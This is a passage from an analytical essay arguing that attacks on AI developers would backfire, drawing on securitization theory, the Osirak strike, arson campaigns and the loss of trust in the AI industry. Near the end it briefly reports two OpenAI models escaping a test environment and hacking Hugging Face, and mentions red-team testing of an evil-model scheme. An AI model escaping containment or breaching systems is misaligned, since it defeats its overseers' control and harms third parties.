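An attack that doesn't sway voters could still change how officials and companies handle AI. Opponents of violence predict that attacks on AI developers would start *securitization*, in which people come to treat an issue as a security threat that justifies measures outside normal politics. They expect this to lead to more secrecy and a faster race. If they are right, these effects would add to *c*, the increase in risk through an attack's other effects.

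### How an issue becomes a security threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. As Baele and Thomson describe it in *Securitization Theory*, someone with influence, such as a president or a lobby group, declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value. If an audience accepts the claim, the government can take exceptional measures that people would not otherwise have tolerated. The declaration by itself is called a "securitizing move", and it often meets resistance.

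In September 2014, for example, President Obama called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a potential threat to global security and announced a military command center in Liberia. In 2020 many leaders compared the fight against Covid-19 to a war and ordered lockdowns, while Sweden mostly avoided such language and appealed to individual responsibility. The theory applies whether or not the danger is real, and it extends well beyond war. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists the environment, the economy, society and politics as other areas the 1998 book covers.

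Buzan and colleagues usually thought securitization was bad, because an emergency leaves less room to argue about what to do. Other scholars reply that some emergencies are real and justify exceptional measures.

People who fear extinction from AI can hardly object to all securitization, since they attempt it themselves. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, count warnings of existential risk from AI as securitizing moves, and a worldwide ban on training the largest models would be an exceptional measure. The key issue is who or what people see as the threat. Campaigners say governments should restrain AI developers because AI threatens humanity. After an attack, officials could instead present AI's critics as a danger to developers and argue for restraining the critics.

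### From an attack to a faster race

Opponents of violence predict that a government would respond to an attack by protecting AI companies as national assets. Officials and executives would then move decisions about AI into classified or otherwise closed meetings, so outsiders could check less of what they do. Companies and agencies would start to prefer leaders who are comfortable with secrecy and speed. Those leaders would speed up AI work and take less care for fear that a rival would get ahead, a pattern called *racing*.

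| Predicted effect of attacks | Evidence |
|---|---|
| More state protection for the targets | Good, from earlier arson campaigns |
| Decisions move to closed settings | Some, but it did not happen after the arson |
| Less outside scrutiny | Likely if decisions are closed |
| Leaders chosen for secrecy and speed | Mostly conjecture |
| More racing | Some from Osirak, none from AI |
| Less cooperation between the United States and China | Mostly conjecture |
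| Wider surveillance of peaceful critics | Good, from earlier arson campaigns |
| Staged attacks blamed on safety advocates | Conjecture, with one loosely similar case |

A state should protect people from murder whatever their job, so extra guards for AI staff are not harmful in themselves, but it would be harmful if officials then shielded the companies' work from rules and criticism. Closer ties between the companies and security agencies would make that easier, and the companies wanted such ties before anyone attacked them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both emphasized partnership with the government on security, including sharing classified intelligence about threats.

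The best support for the move to closed settings comes from research on disease. Baele and Thomson cite the political scientist Stefan Elbe, who argued that treating HIV/AIDS as a security issue shifted the response away from civil society and toward military and intelligence organizations.

But security language doesn't always lead to secrecy. Guo and Zhang examined which words appear near each other in official texts on AI from 2023 to 2025. In their view, the European Union, the United States and China have all made AI a security matter, yet the European texts center on certification, technical documents and checks by approved bodies, a bureaucratic process with published rules. Word patterns cannot show how officials make decisions, and the American texts include an executive order that President Trump has since revoked. Still, the European case suggests that a country's existing institutions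 strongly influence how it responds once it treats AI as a threat.

If decisions did become secret, the loss of scrutiny could be serious. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) explain in *Security practices in AI development* that testers can try only a small sample of the requests a language model might receive, so a model that passes every test may still be unsafe. Having fewer outside testers would reduce the chance of finding problems a company had missed. A company can protect its staff without excluding these testers, since it can keep an engineer's home address private and still share its test results. After an attack, though, it could cite security as a reason to withhold both.

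The prediction about leaders has little evidence behind it. The political scientists Lasse Laustsen and Michael Bang Petersen have found that people who see their group as being in conflict tend to prefer more dominant leaders. That finding concerns the public's preferences and may not apply to how a company's board picks a chief executive. Some frightened leaders might race to finish before the next attack, but others might slow down or resign.

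The whole chain from an attack to racing is less likely than any one of its steps. If each of the five steps had a 70 percent chance of following the one before, the chance of all five happening would be about 17 percent. But some of the harm would come early in the chain, since a loss of scrutiny would be dangerous even if nobody worked any faster.

### Cooperation with China

Treating AI as a security matter could also make an AI treaty between the United States and China harder to reach. Elbe argues that treating HIV/AIDS as a threat to defend against favored national responses over international cooperation.

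Opponents of violence add that the Chinese government, which does not tolerate political violence by private groups, would refuse to deal with a movement that had a violent fringe. Guo and Zhang's results make this somewhat more plausible. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and in China's official AI texts the word most strongly associated with it was "stability". Officials who associate AI safety with stability might see a movement known for firebombs as a threat to it.

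But governments would negotiate the treaty, and Chinese officials could accept limits on AI without liking the Western activists who first asked for them. A shared fear of terrorism can even lead governments to cooperate. In 2002 the United States designated a Uyghur militant group as a terrorist organization, as Beijing had wanted. That kind of cooperation would help catch people who attack AI companies, but it would not limit what the companies build.

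Countries can negotiate limits on something even when they see it as a threat to their survival. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals in 1972, when each saw the other's missiles as a mortal danger, and they negotiated much of the agreement in secret. Secret negotiations can therefore produce arms control if the leaders on both sides want it, and the damage from an attack on AI developers would depend on whether it made those leaders want it less.

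### Arson by environmental and animal-rights radicals

Radical environmental and animal-rights groups in the United States provide a test of the early steps. The FBI counted more than 1,100 crimes by such groups between 1976 and 2004, with about $110 million in damage, much of it from arson.

The government's response favored the targets. Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Protection Act in 1992 and replaced it in 2006 with the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, which also protects people and businesses connected to a company that uses animals. In 2005 a senior FBI official called environmental and animal-rights extremists the leading domestic terrorism threat in the United States, although their attacks there were not known to have killed anyone. In 2007 a federal judge in Oregon applied a terrorism enhancement, which can lengthen a sentence, to several members of a group that had committed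 a series of arsons.

Peaceful groups came under suspicion too. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed FBI investigations of several advocacy groups, including Greenpeace and People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals. The review found that agents had prolonged some investigations without adequate grounds and had filed some cases of nonviolent civil disobedience under "acts of terrorism", which put the people involved on a watch list. It did not find that the FBI had chosen the groups for their opinions.

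It is harder to show that the new law silenced anyone. The 2006 Act exempts peaceful picketing and lawful boycotts. Five activists sued, saying fear of prosecution had kept them from lawful protest, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that their fear was too speculative for the case to proceed. Part of the government's response is also explained by the attacks of September 11, 2001, which gave the FBI a new focus on terrorism and made the terrorist label far more damaging. The same arsons might therefore have had milder consequences in another decade.

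The later steps did not follow. Ordinary agencies and courts kept making decisions about forests, pollution and laboratory animals. In April 2007, less than five months after the terrorism law took effect, a group of states and environmental organizations won a Supreme Court case that allowed the federal government to regulate greenhouse gases. There is no sign that logging companies or laboratories worked faster because of the arsons. But no American president saw logging as a race with China on which the country's survival depended. AI is closer to being seen that way, so the later steps are more plausible for AI than they were for forestry.

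AI's critics may be monitored even without further attacks. Sledge and Biddle (2026), in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, describe a police document about searching social media for posts opposing AI data centers, and Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, reports on monitoring by a company. Both reports appeared after the firebombing of Altman's home, but the timing alone does not show that the attack caused the monitoring. The legal tools for a wider crackdown also already exist. In a July 2026 article on Techdirt's *domestic terrorism* page, Melinda Haas says that a presidential security directive is behind a wave of terrorism prosecutions of left-wing protesters. An attack by one supporter of a movement would make it easier for a government with such tools to treat the movement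 as dangerous.

A crackdown on lawful protest could also encourage more violence. Campaigners often tell angry supporters that peaceful methods might still work, which is harder to believe if the police put people on watch lists for sitting in a road.

### Staged attacks and false blame

Once the public expects violence from a movement, an opponent could stage an attack and blame the movement, which would have trouble proving its innocence. There is no evidence that anyone has done this to AI safety advocates, so this is conjecture.

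The animal-rights movement offers a loosely similar case, though the culprit was real. In 1988 police arrested an activist who had brought a bomb to the Connecticut headquarters of a surgical equipment company. A security firm working for the company had paid informants to befriend her, and one of them had driven her there.

Investigators can blame the wrong people for an attack even when nobody has plotted to frame them. In 1990 a bomb exploded in a car carrying two organizers from the environmental group Earth First! in Oakland, California. FBI agents and local police accused the two victims of transporting the bomb. Prosecutors never charged them, and in 2002 a federal jury awarded $4.4 million to one of them and to the estate of the other, who had died. Some environmentalists had sabotaged logging equipment before, which probably made the accusation easier to believe.

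Safety advocates would be unwise to respond to a real attack by suggesting it was staged. Without proof, the claim would look like an excuse and undermine their condemnation of the attacker.

### The strike on Iraq's reactor

The later steps of the chain involve secrecy and speed, and their best-known precedent is a military strike. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that French companies were building near Baghdad, because Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb.

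According to *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, Iraqi scientists had explored ways of getting a bomb before the strike, but the country had no organized weapons program. Afterward, Saddam Hussein secretly set one up. He released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention and put him in charge of enriching uranium, another way to make material for a bomb. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000. Hamza's claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war proved unreliable, so this figure may be too. But inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War found a much larger program than they had expected.

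Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the strike also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path, while greatly increasing its commitment to building a bomb. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began ten years later, and defenders of the strike count this as a success. But Richard Betts argued in *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006) that the strike did not delay Iraq and may have sped it up, partly because inspectors and French technicians would have made it hard to misuse the reactor unnoticed.

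Nobody can know what Iraq would have done without the strike. Iraq was at war with Iran, which had also attacked the reactor in 1980. Hal Brands and David Palkki, historians who studied captured Iraqi records, found that Saddam had wanted a bomb for use against Israel since before 1981. He might have ordered a secret program anyway, although the timing of the order suggests that the strike led him to do so sooner.

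Some effects of Israel's strike on Iraq depended on its being the act of a state. It humiliated a dictator who could multiply a budget by decree and who expected further conflict with Israel. A firebomb thrown by one person does not threaten a government in this way. AI companies also have less room to speed up than Iraq did. Iraq's effort had been modest, whereas the leading developers already buy about as much computing as their funding and the available supply allow.

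Governments could afford to spend far more on frontier AI than they do now if they saw it as an emergency. Two other lessons from Iraq apply to private attacks. Iraq's scientists kept their knowledge when they lost the reactor, as AI researchers would if they lost a building. Iraq's work also moved from a site that international inspectors visited to sites they did not know about. An attack could likewise push AI research into secrecy without stopping it.

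### A race that began without violence

The main objection to this predicted chain of events is that governments and companies were describing AI as a security race years before anyone attacked a developer, so an attack cannot have caused the race.

Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* documents how common this language had become. It uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that a country should win the AI race first and deal with safety later, because speed is worth more to national security than oversight. When Trump took office in 2025, he revoked the previous administration's AI order as a threat to American leadership. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it rather than burden developers with European-style rules. OpenAI warned the government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a global competition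 that policy would decide. Congress considered but did not pass a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

China's government uses similar language. President Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. When China issued rules for generative AI in 2023, it dropped a licensing requirement from the draft but kept controls on political content. Abiri thinks the race also weakened international agreements. Governments made only one firm commitment in the declaration they signed at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley Park, which was to meet again.

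This is good evidence that racing can start without violence. It also limits how much an attack could add. Suppose an attack multiplies the odds of a secretive, race-first policy by 1.5. That would raise a 95 percent chance of such a policy only to about 97 percent, but it would raise a 50 percent chance to 60 percent.

The objection is therefore strongest for people who think the race is already settled policy, but there are reasons to doubt that it is. Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice fails on its own terms, partly because a technical lead soon disappears. In one public ranking of chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Writers on national security have also begun to question the idea of a race for a decisive weapon. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues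 that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. An attack would do the most damage if officials were starting to listen to these arguments, because it would give supporters of the race a new reason to ignore them.

An attack could also make people who worry about AI look dangerous. The rhetoric Abiri collects presents China as the threat and regulation as a handicap, but it does not present these critics as dangerous. An attacker would supply evidence that they are, so violence would most likely increase suspicion and surveillance of critics rather than speed up development.

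### Whether government control might be an improvement

Some people would welcome a much larger role for the state in AI. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that AI companies should be nationalized because their work is deeply dangerous. If this view is right, an attack that led the government to take over the companies might reduce the danger by accident.

There is a serious argument that control by one government could slow AI down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a single national project would make it easier to slow or halt development later, because fewer developers would have to agree. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) adds that the government could end large training runs outside its own project just by taking control of the computing power they need. That would end the race between American companies.

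Both papers also describe how this could go wrong. A national project might accelerate, and China might respond by joining an arms race or by threatening sabotage. A careless project could be worse than leaving AI to private companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that a national project would concentrate enough power to endanger democracy and would alarm other countries. It favors a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, in which several governments would share decisions. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control altogether.

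Whether state control would help therefore depends on why the state takes control. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A government that took over AI companies because it feared their products would have reason to slow their work, but one that did so to protect the companies from attackers would be more likely to follow the commission's advice.

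The original Manhattan Project shows how hard it can be to stop such a program once under way. The United States began it partly because it feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The project continued, and only one scientist is known to have left for reasons of conscience.

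## Why careful developers would bear most of the cost

Opponents of violence argue that attacks would do the most harm to the developers who take AI's dangers most seriously, because they are also the easiest to threaten. These developers tend to talk openly about what could go wrong and to meet their critics, and some work in cities where many AI activists live. A secretive company, or one on another continent, attracts less attention from people who are angry about AI. Threats might also drive away a careful company's most worried employees first. If this is right, violence would help less careful companies, which people afraid of extinction should least want to win.

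### How a disruption shortens the time for safety

Suppose a careful developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, which is less careful. When it reaches a dangerous level of capability, it can spend up to three months testing its system and making it safer before the rival gets there too. Now suppose an attack stops its work for a month. The careful developer reaches that level a month late, but the rival still gets there on the original date, which leaves at most two months for safety work.

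More generally, if the developer's lead is L, and a disruption delays it by d and its rival by r, then

time for safety = L − d + r

| Who loses a month | Time left for safety |
|---|---|
| Only the careful developer | 2 months |
| Both developers | 3 months |
| Only the rival | 4 months |

Attacking the careless company instead, as the last row might seem to recommend, may do little for the careful developer's lead, because that lead is the gap to the closest of several rivals. If a second rival is a week behind the first, delaying the first by a month lengthens the lead by only a week, because the second is then the closest. Delaying the careful developer by a month shortens its lead by the full month. If a one-month disruption hit one of these three companies at random, the careful developer would lose about a week of its lead on average.

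The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly three months, and the leading American companies are even closer together. A developer that is two weeks ahead and loses a month ends up two weeks behind, so in a close race an attack could change which company finishes first.

The example also assumes that a careful developer would use its lead for safety, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. The first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment from the current version, arguing that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that such commitments made little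 sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

Anthropic's reasoning is similar to the lead-time example, and it suits the company commercially because it is a reason to keep building. How much safety work a disruption would prevent depends on how the leading developer planned to use its lead. A month's disruption would prevent about ten days of safety work if the developer had planned to spend a third of its lead on safety, and none if it had planned to spend no time on it.

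### How much the companies differ

The latest independent comparison of company practice is the July *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to June 3. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports. Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. On a scale where an A is worth 4, the top three scored 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

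The three companies with the best safety grades also had the highest capability scores in October, as the argument requires. The difference between them and the rest seems to be lasting. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), which announced the previous edition of the index, reported that the top performers were already pulling away from the others.

The index is weaker evidence that careful companies are more open, because the reviewers graded companies partly on openness. A company could take great care in private and still score badly. Ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information. In that category, three companies got a B+ or a B−, and no other company got above a D+.

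Someone who fears extinction would care most about existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could escape human control. The best grade in that category was a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F, according to a summary from the Future of Life Institute. The top three companies still did better than the others, but their grades were very poor.

A careful developer can also influence its competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework for frontier models, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Laws in California, New York and the European Union also drew on these frameworks. If threats made such a company more secretive, others would have less to copy. But companies can also follow each other in weakening their commitments. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta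 had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and that some cited what their competitors were doing.

### Who receives the threats

Ellis, Elinson and Li reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in July 2026 (*The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*) that San Francisco police had responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. These two companies have the highest safety grades, which is consistent with the argument that careful developers would bear most of the harm.

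This evidence is weak, though. Police records from San Francisco feature companies with offices there, and cannot show whether companies elsewhere received fewer threats. Companies that report threats will also seem to receive more of them. One of the incidents described in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026) is public because Anthropic went to the police, which a more secretive company might not have done.

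Lin also cites the security firm Liferaft's finding that online threats against AI executives and data centers rose sevenfold between late February and May 2026. That suggests a sharp rise across the industry, although Liferaft sells threat monitoring and stands to gain from such findings. The published figure doesn't separate threats by company, so it can't show whether careful developers received more than their share.

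The motives fit the argument less well. The threats against Anthropic that Lin describes include one from a customer who wanted a refund, one from a person who accused the company of stealing their work, and one that the sender said was a joke. Lin does not link any of them to a fear of extinction. Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026), an Italian account of the *Journal*'s reporting, attributes the hostility mainly to worries about jobs, the environment and social stability. People with these grievances have little reason to care which company tests its models most thoroughly. The anger also extends beyond developers. Fortune's (2026) article about the attack on Altman's home described a wider, sometimes violent backlash against data centers and people who support AI.

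The most famous executives may simply receive the most threats. An analyst quoted in Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *The backlash against Big Tech is getting violent* says that better-known chief executives need more protection, and that much depends on how contentious their industry is. Altman runs the company behind the best-known chatbot, so fame, rather than OpenAI's safety practices, could explain the April attack.

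This objection weakens the argument but does not refute it, because careful developers would still bear more of the harm if they were the famous ones, whatever the attackers' reasons. The two groups partly overlap at present. OpenAI and Anthropic are both famous and near the top of the index, but Meta and xAI are famous too, and xAI got a failing grade. If attackers choose whom to threaten by fame, the harm falls on more companies than if they singled out the careful ones.

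### Whether threats would discourage candor

Companies that warn about the dangers of AI may also attract hostility by doing so. Fortune (2026) partly blames the backlash on predictions of job losses, such as Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's warning that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Il Post makes a similar point about executives' apocalyptic forecasts, and adds that executives have recently begun to play down the dangers. Ellis and colleagues found that the threats have made executives reconsider how they talk about their products.

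If executives conclude that candor is dangerous, the public will hear fewer warnings from the people who know most about the technology. That would be a loss even if every company were equally careless. But public warnings are a poor guide to which companies are careful. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has also predicted that AI will soon automate most white-collar tasks, and such a forecast can also serve as advertising. By contrast, the index's reviewers found that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sounded reassuring while their companies' commercial conduct was less reassuring.

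### Whether worried employees would leave first

A threat could be enough to make an employee resign if they already doubt whether they should work at an AI company. After an attack by someone who feared human extinction, employees might also become suspicious of colleagues who share that fear. The company might then replace those who leave with people who worry less about the risks of AI.

Some worried employees do leave. In February 2026, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had resigned and publicly warned of the risks. But they left because of the technology, not threats, and the report came two months before the attack on Altman's home. Other safety researchers may stay because they think their work is needed, and a threat could make them more loyal to their colleagues. There is no good evidence on which reaction is more common.

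Even if threats led employees worried about extinction to resign at twice the rate of their colleagues, the company might not change much. If a developer had 1,000 employees, 200 of them worried, and lost 10 percent of the worried employees and 5 percent of the others, the worried share would fall from 20 percent to about 19. The loss would be more serious if the people who left ran the safety tests or had the standing to delay a release.

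### If no leading company is careful

Many critics would reject the description "careful developer" and say the index's top grades went to the least bad companies. Its reviewers judged the industry's efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate". One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies were planning to release new systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe. The reviewers also criticized Anthropic's military work. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's February rewrite of the policy dropped a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

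How much a company is to blame is a poor guide to what an attack on it would achieve. Some people hold that companies which warn of catastrophe while building the technology are the most to blame, because they cannot plead ignorance. There is some truth in this, since we usually judge a driver who knows the brakes are faulty more harshly than one who does not. But if the company that understands the danger loses a month, a company that dismisses it may get ahead. The reviewers said that Mistral's leaders, for example, consistently play down the risks of frontier AI.

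The strength of this argument depends on how much the companies differ in how safe they are. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if the careful company builds superintelligence first and 30 percent if its rival does. An attack that makes the rival 10 percentage points more likely to get there first then raises the overall risk by one percentage point. If the two figures are 29 and 30 percent, the increase is a tenth of a point, and even a small benefit from delay could outweigh it.

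A version of the lead-time argument still holds when companies are equally careful, provided that whichever one is ahead would use some of its lead for safety. Shortening the lead then leaves less time for safety work. If no company would use its lead this way, this version fails too.

The argument is least useful to people who expect any company's superintelligence to kill everyone. They would put both percentages close to 100, so to them it hardly matters who wins. Yudkowsky's case against violence holds even if no company is better than another, because it relies on how easily others would replace whatever an attacker removed and on the need for a treaty that binds every company.

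## What safety advocates would lose inside companies and governments

The *inside game* is the attempt to make AI safer by working in or with companies and governments, and the *outside game* is public pressure on them. The inside game depends on trust, because companies must be willing to let outsiders examine their unreleased models and officials must be willing to meet with advocates. Opponents of violence argue that attacks would destroy this trust, and with it much of safety advocates' influence.

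### What the inside game has achieved

Some advocates test models. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR had already placed a tester there for three weeks with instructions to imagine being an evil version of Claude, Anthropic's model. The tester concluded that frontier models were still too bad at key parts of an evil model's scheme to do meaningful damage (Wiblin, 2026).

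Governments also test frontier AI. In spring 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed testing agreements with three more companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

Researchers at rival companies sometimes share results that bear on safety. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which companies rarely release. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on this measure, and pass each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gave Anthropic's own figures and described the measure's drawbacks.

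Whistleblowers have changed company policy. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected this to cost him his shares. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them.

Advocates also brief legislators and help them write laws. Encode and the Secure AI Project, two groups concerned with AI safety, officially sponsored SB 53, a 2025 California law. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and protects employees who report catastrophic dangers.

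### The July 2026 petition

The clearest example of pressure from employees is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on July 28, 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Pachocki, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan, among the signatories. A week earlier, the industry had learned that two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

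The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research, reasoning that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They wanted the tools in case the world needs them, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Support varied by company. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers that found 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 267 anonymous signatories out of 1,134 in an unofficial copy of the list made on the first day. People have many reasons to withhold their names, but some of them probably feared for their careers.

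OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. In September, five state legislators behind the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois went further than the petition by calling on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Later that month, companies signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside evaluators. The administration still preferred cooperating with companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

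At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined possible legislation, including a limit on how quickly AI may improve its own successors. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed a training run by at least six weeks. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

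It is hard to say how much of this the petition caused. The Hugging Face breach alarmed many people who never signed the petition, and the state legislators didn't mention it when they cited AI systems hacking companies. The international tools were still proposals in early December. The think tank IFP had used the petition to support its recommendations to the US government, including one to prepare ways of verifying an agreement with China. But the petition made it harder to claim that only outsiders worry about losing control of AI.

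### How violence could close the channels

The petition, the accord and METR's wider access all came after the firebombing of Altman's home in April 2026, so a single attack did not end safety advocates' work inside companies and governments. Repeated attacks, or one by someone with access to a company, could do more damage. These institutions could easily close most of the channels that advocates use.

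| Channel | Who could close it |
|---|---|
| Outside testing | The company |
| Government testing institute | The White House or Congress |
| Shared research | The company |
| Pressure from employees | Managers, within employment law |
| Whistleblowing | Legislators, where a law protects it |
| Briefings for legislators | Each legislator |

A company frightened by attacks might start vetting testers and job applicants by their beliefs. Suppose one in 10,000 people who fear extinction from AI would ever become violent. Rejecting everyone with this fear would turn away 9,999 harmless people for each dangerous one, and would still miss attackers with other grievances. The company might do it anyway, because most of the harm from losing careful people would fall on others, while its security staff would be blamed for letting an attacker in.

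Such vetting would also weaken a form of pressure that Amodei describes. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in presenting his company as influential, but the mechanism is plausible. It works only while companies want to hire people who care about safety. Vetting by belief is least likely at Anthropic, whose chief executive has publicly expressed the same fear, and more likely at companies where few managers share it.

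Critics already on the staff could also come under suspicion. After an attack, an employee who asks for details of the company's security to look for weaknesses could appear to be preparing another attack. The company could describe any whistleblower's leak as a danger to its staff.

Violence might also unite other employees. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in March 2026 more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported their rival in court after the Pentagon labeled it a "supply-chain risk". They were defending a company they thought the government had treated unfairly. A physical threat would give staff a stronger reason to unite, and they might come to see peaceful critics as opponents too.

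Legislators can avoid a group without giving a reason. One who meets safety advocates this year has to consider how a photo of the meeting would look if someone from the advocates' circle attacked an AI company next year. Legislators who already know the subject, such as Bores and Wiener, would probably keep listening, but advocates also need to reach the many who have not taken a position. If governments also moved decisions into closed meetings, advocates would have fewer people to brief.

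The prediction that careful people would avoid the field has the least evidence. A student choosing a career might avoid AI safety if friends or employers associated it with terrorism. Others might join because the danger had become more visible. Losing even a few dozen people could matter in a small field, especially if violence put off the most cautious people first.

### Critch on trust

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that a plan to act by force can do harm long before anyone carries it out. He was criticizing the idea of a *pivotal act*, in which the first team to build a safe and very powerful AI would use it to shut down all other such projects, for example by destroying their hardware. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously favored this idea.

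He agrees that an unsafe AI built by someone else could kill everyone, but that doesn't mean the first team has to stop the others itself. Before its AI became that powerful, the team would probably have built other surprising systems. It could show these to influential people with no stake in the dispute, who could then help regulate the technology.

Critch expects a team that plans a pivotal act to have trouble working with other groups, because they have reason to see it as an enemy. As the team grows, its members will start to suspect new colleagues of disloyalty. Employees who move to other companies will take news of the plan with them. Rivals who learn that someone may destroy their property will fear for their safety and race harder. Critch thinks humanity should have some way to shut down dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI developers to be the ones planning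 to use it.

Critch's argument about trust applies to a safety group whose members discuss violence as a last resort, although he was writing about companies with powerful AI and offered predictions rather than measurements. A company that hears of the discussion has reason to keep the group's members out of its offices, even if they never act on it. Jokes can have the same effect, because a listener cannot always tell whether the speaker is serious. A team that could stop all AI development by itself might manage without anyone's trust, but no safety group can do that.

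### British animal-research laboratories

British laboratories that experiment on animals faced decades of threats, arson and bombs. In 2001 masked attackers beat Brian Cass, head of the testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences, outside his home. Many universities came to say as little as possible about their animal research, and many scientists avoided journalists.

The law also encouraged secrecy. A section of the 1986 act governing animal experiments made it a crime for officials to disclose information they had received in confidence. In 2002 a House of Lords committee recommended repealing that section and giving the public better information. The section was older than the campaign against Huntingdon, so the campaign cannot have been the only cause of the secrecy, but it did give institutions a good excuse to keep quiet.

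Attacks declined after police arrested leaders of the campaign in 2007. In 2012, after a poll suggested that public support for animal research was falling, more than 40 organizations promised greater openness. In May 2014, 72 organizations signed the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research. They agreed to explain when, how and why they use animals, to give the public more chances to learn about the work and to report their progress every year. Signatories have since put figures, photographs and virtual laboratory tours online.

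A general commitment to openness came roughly seven years after the arrests. A similar delay in AI would be a serious setback for someone who expects superintelligence within five years.

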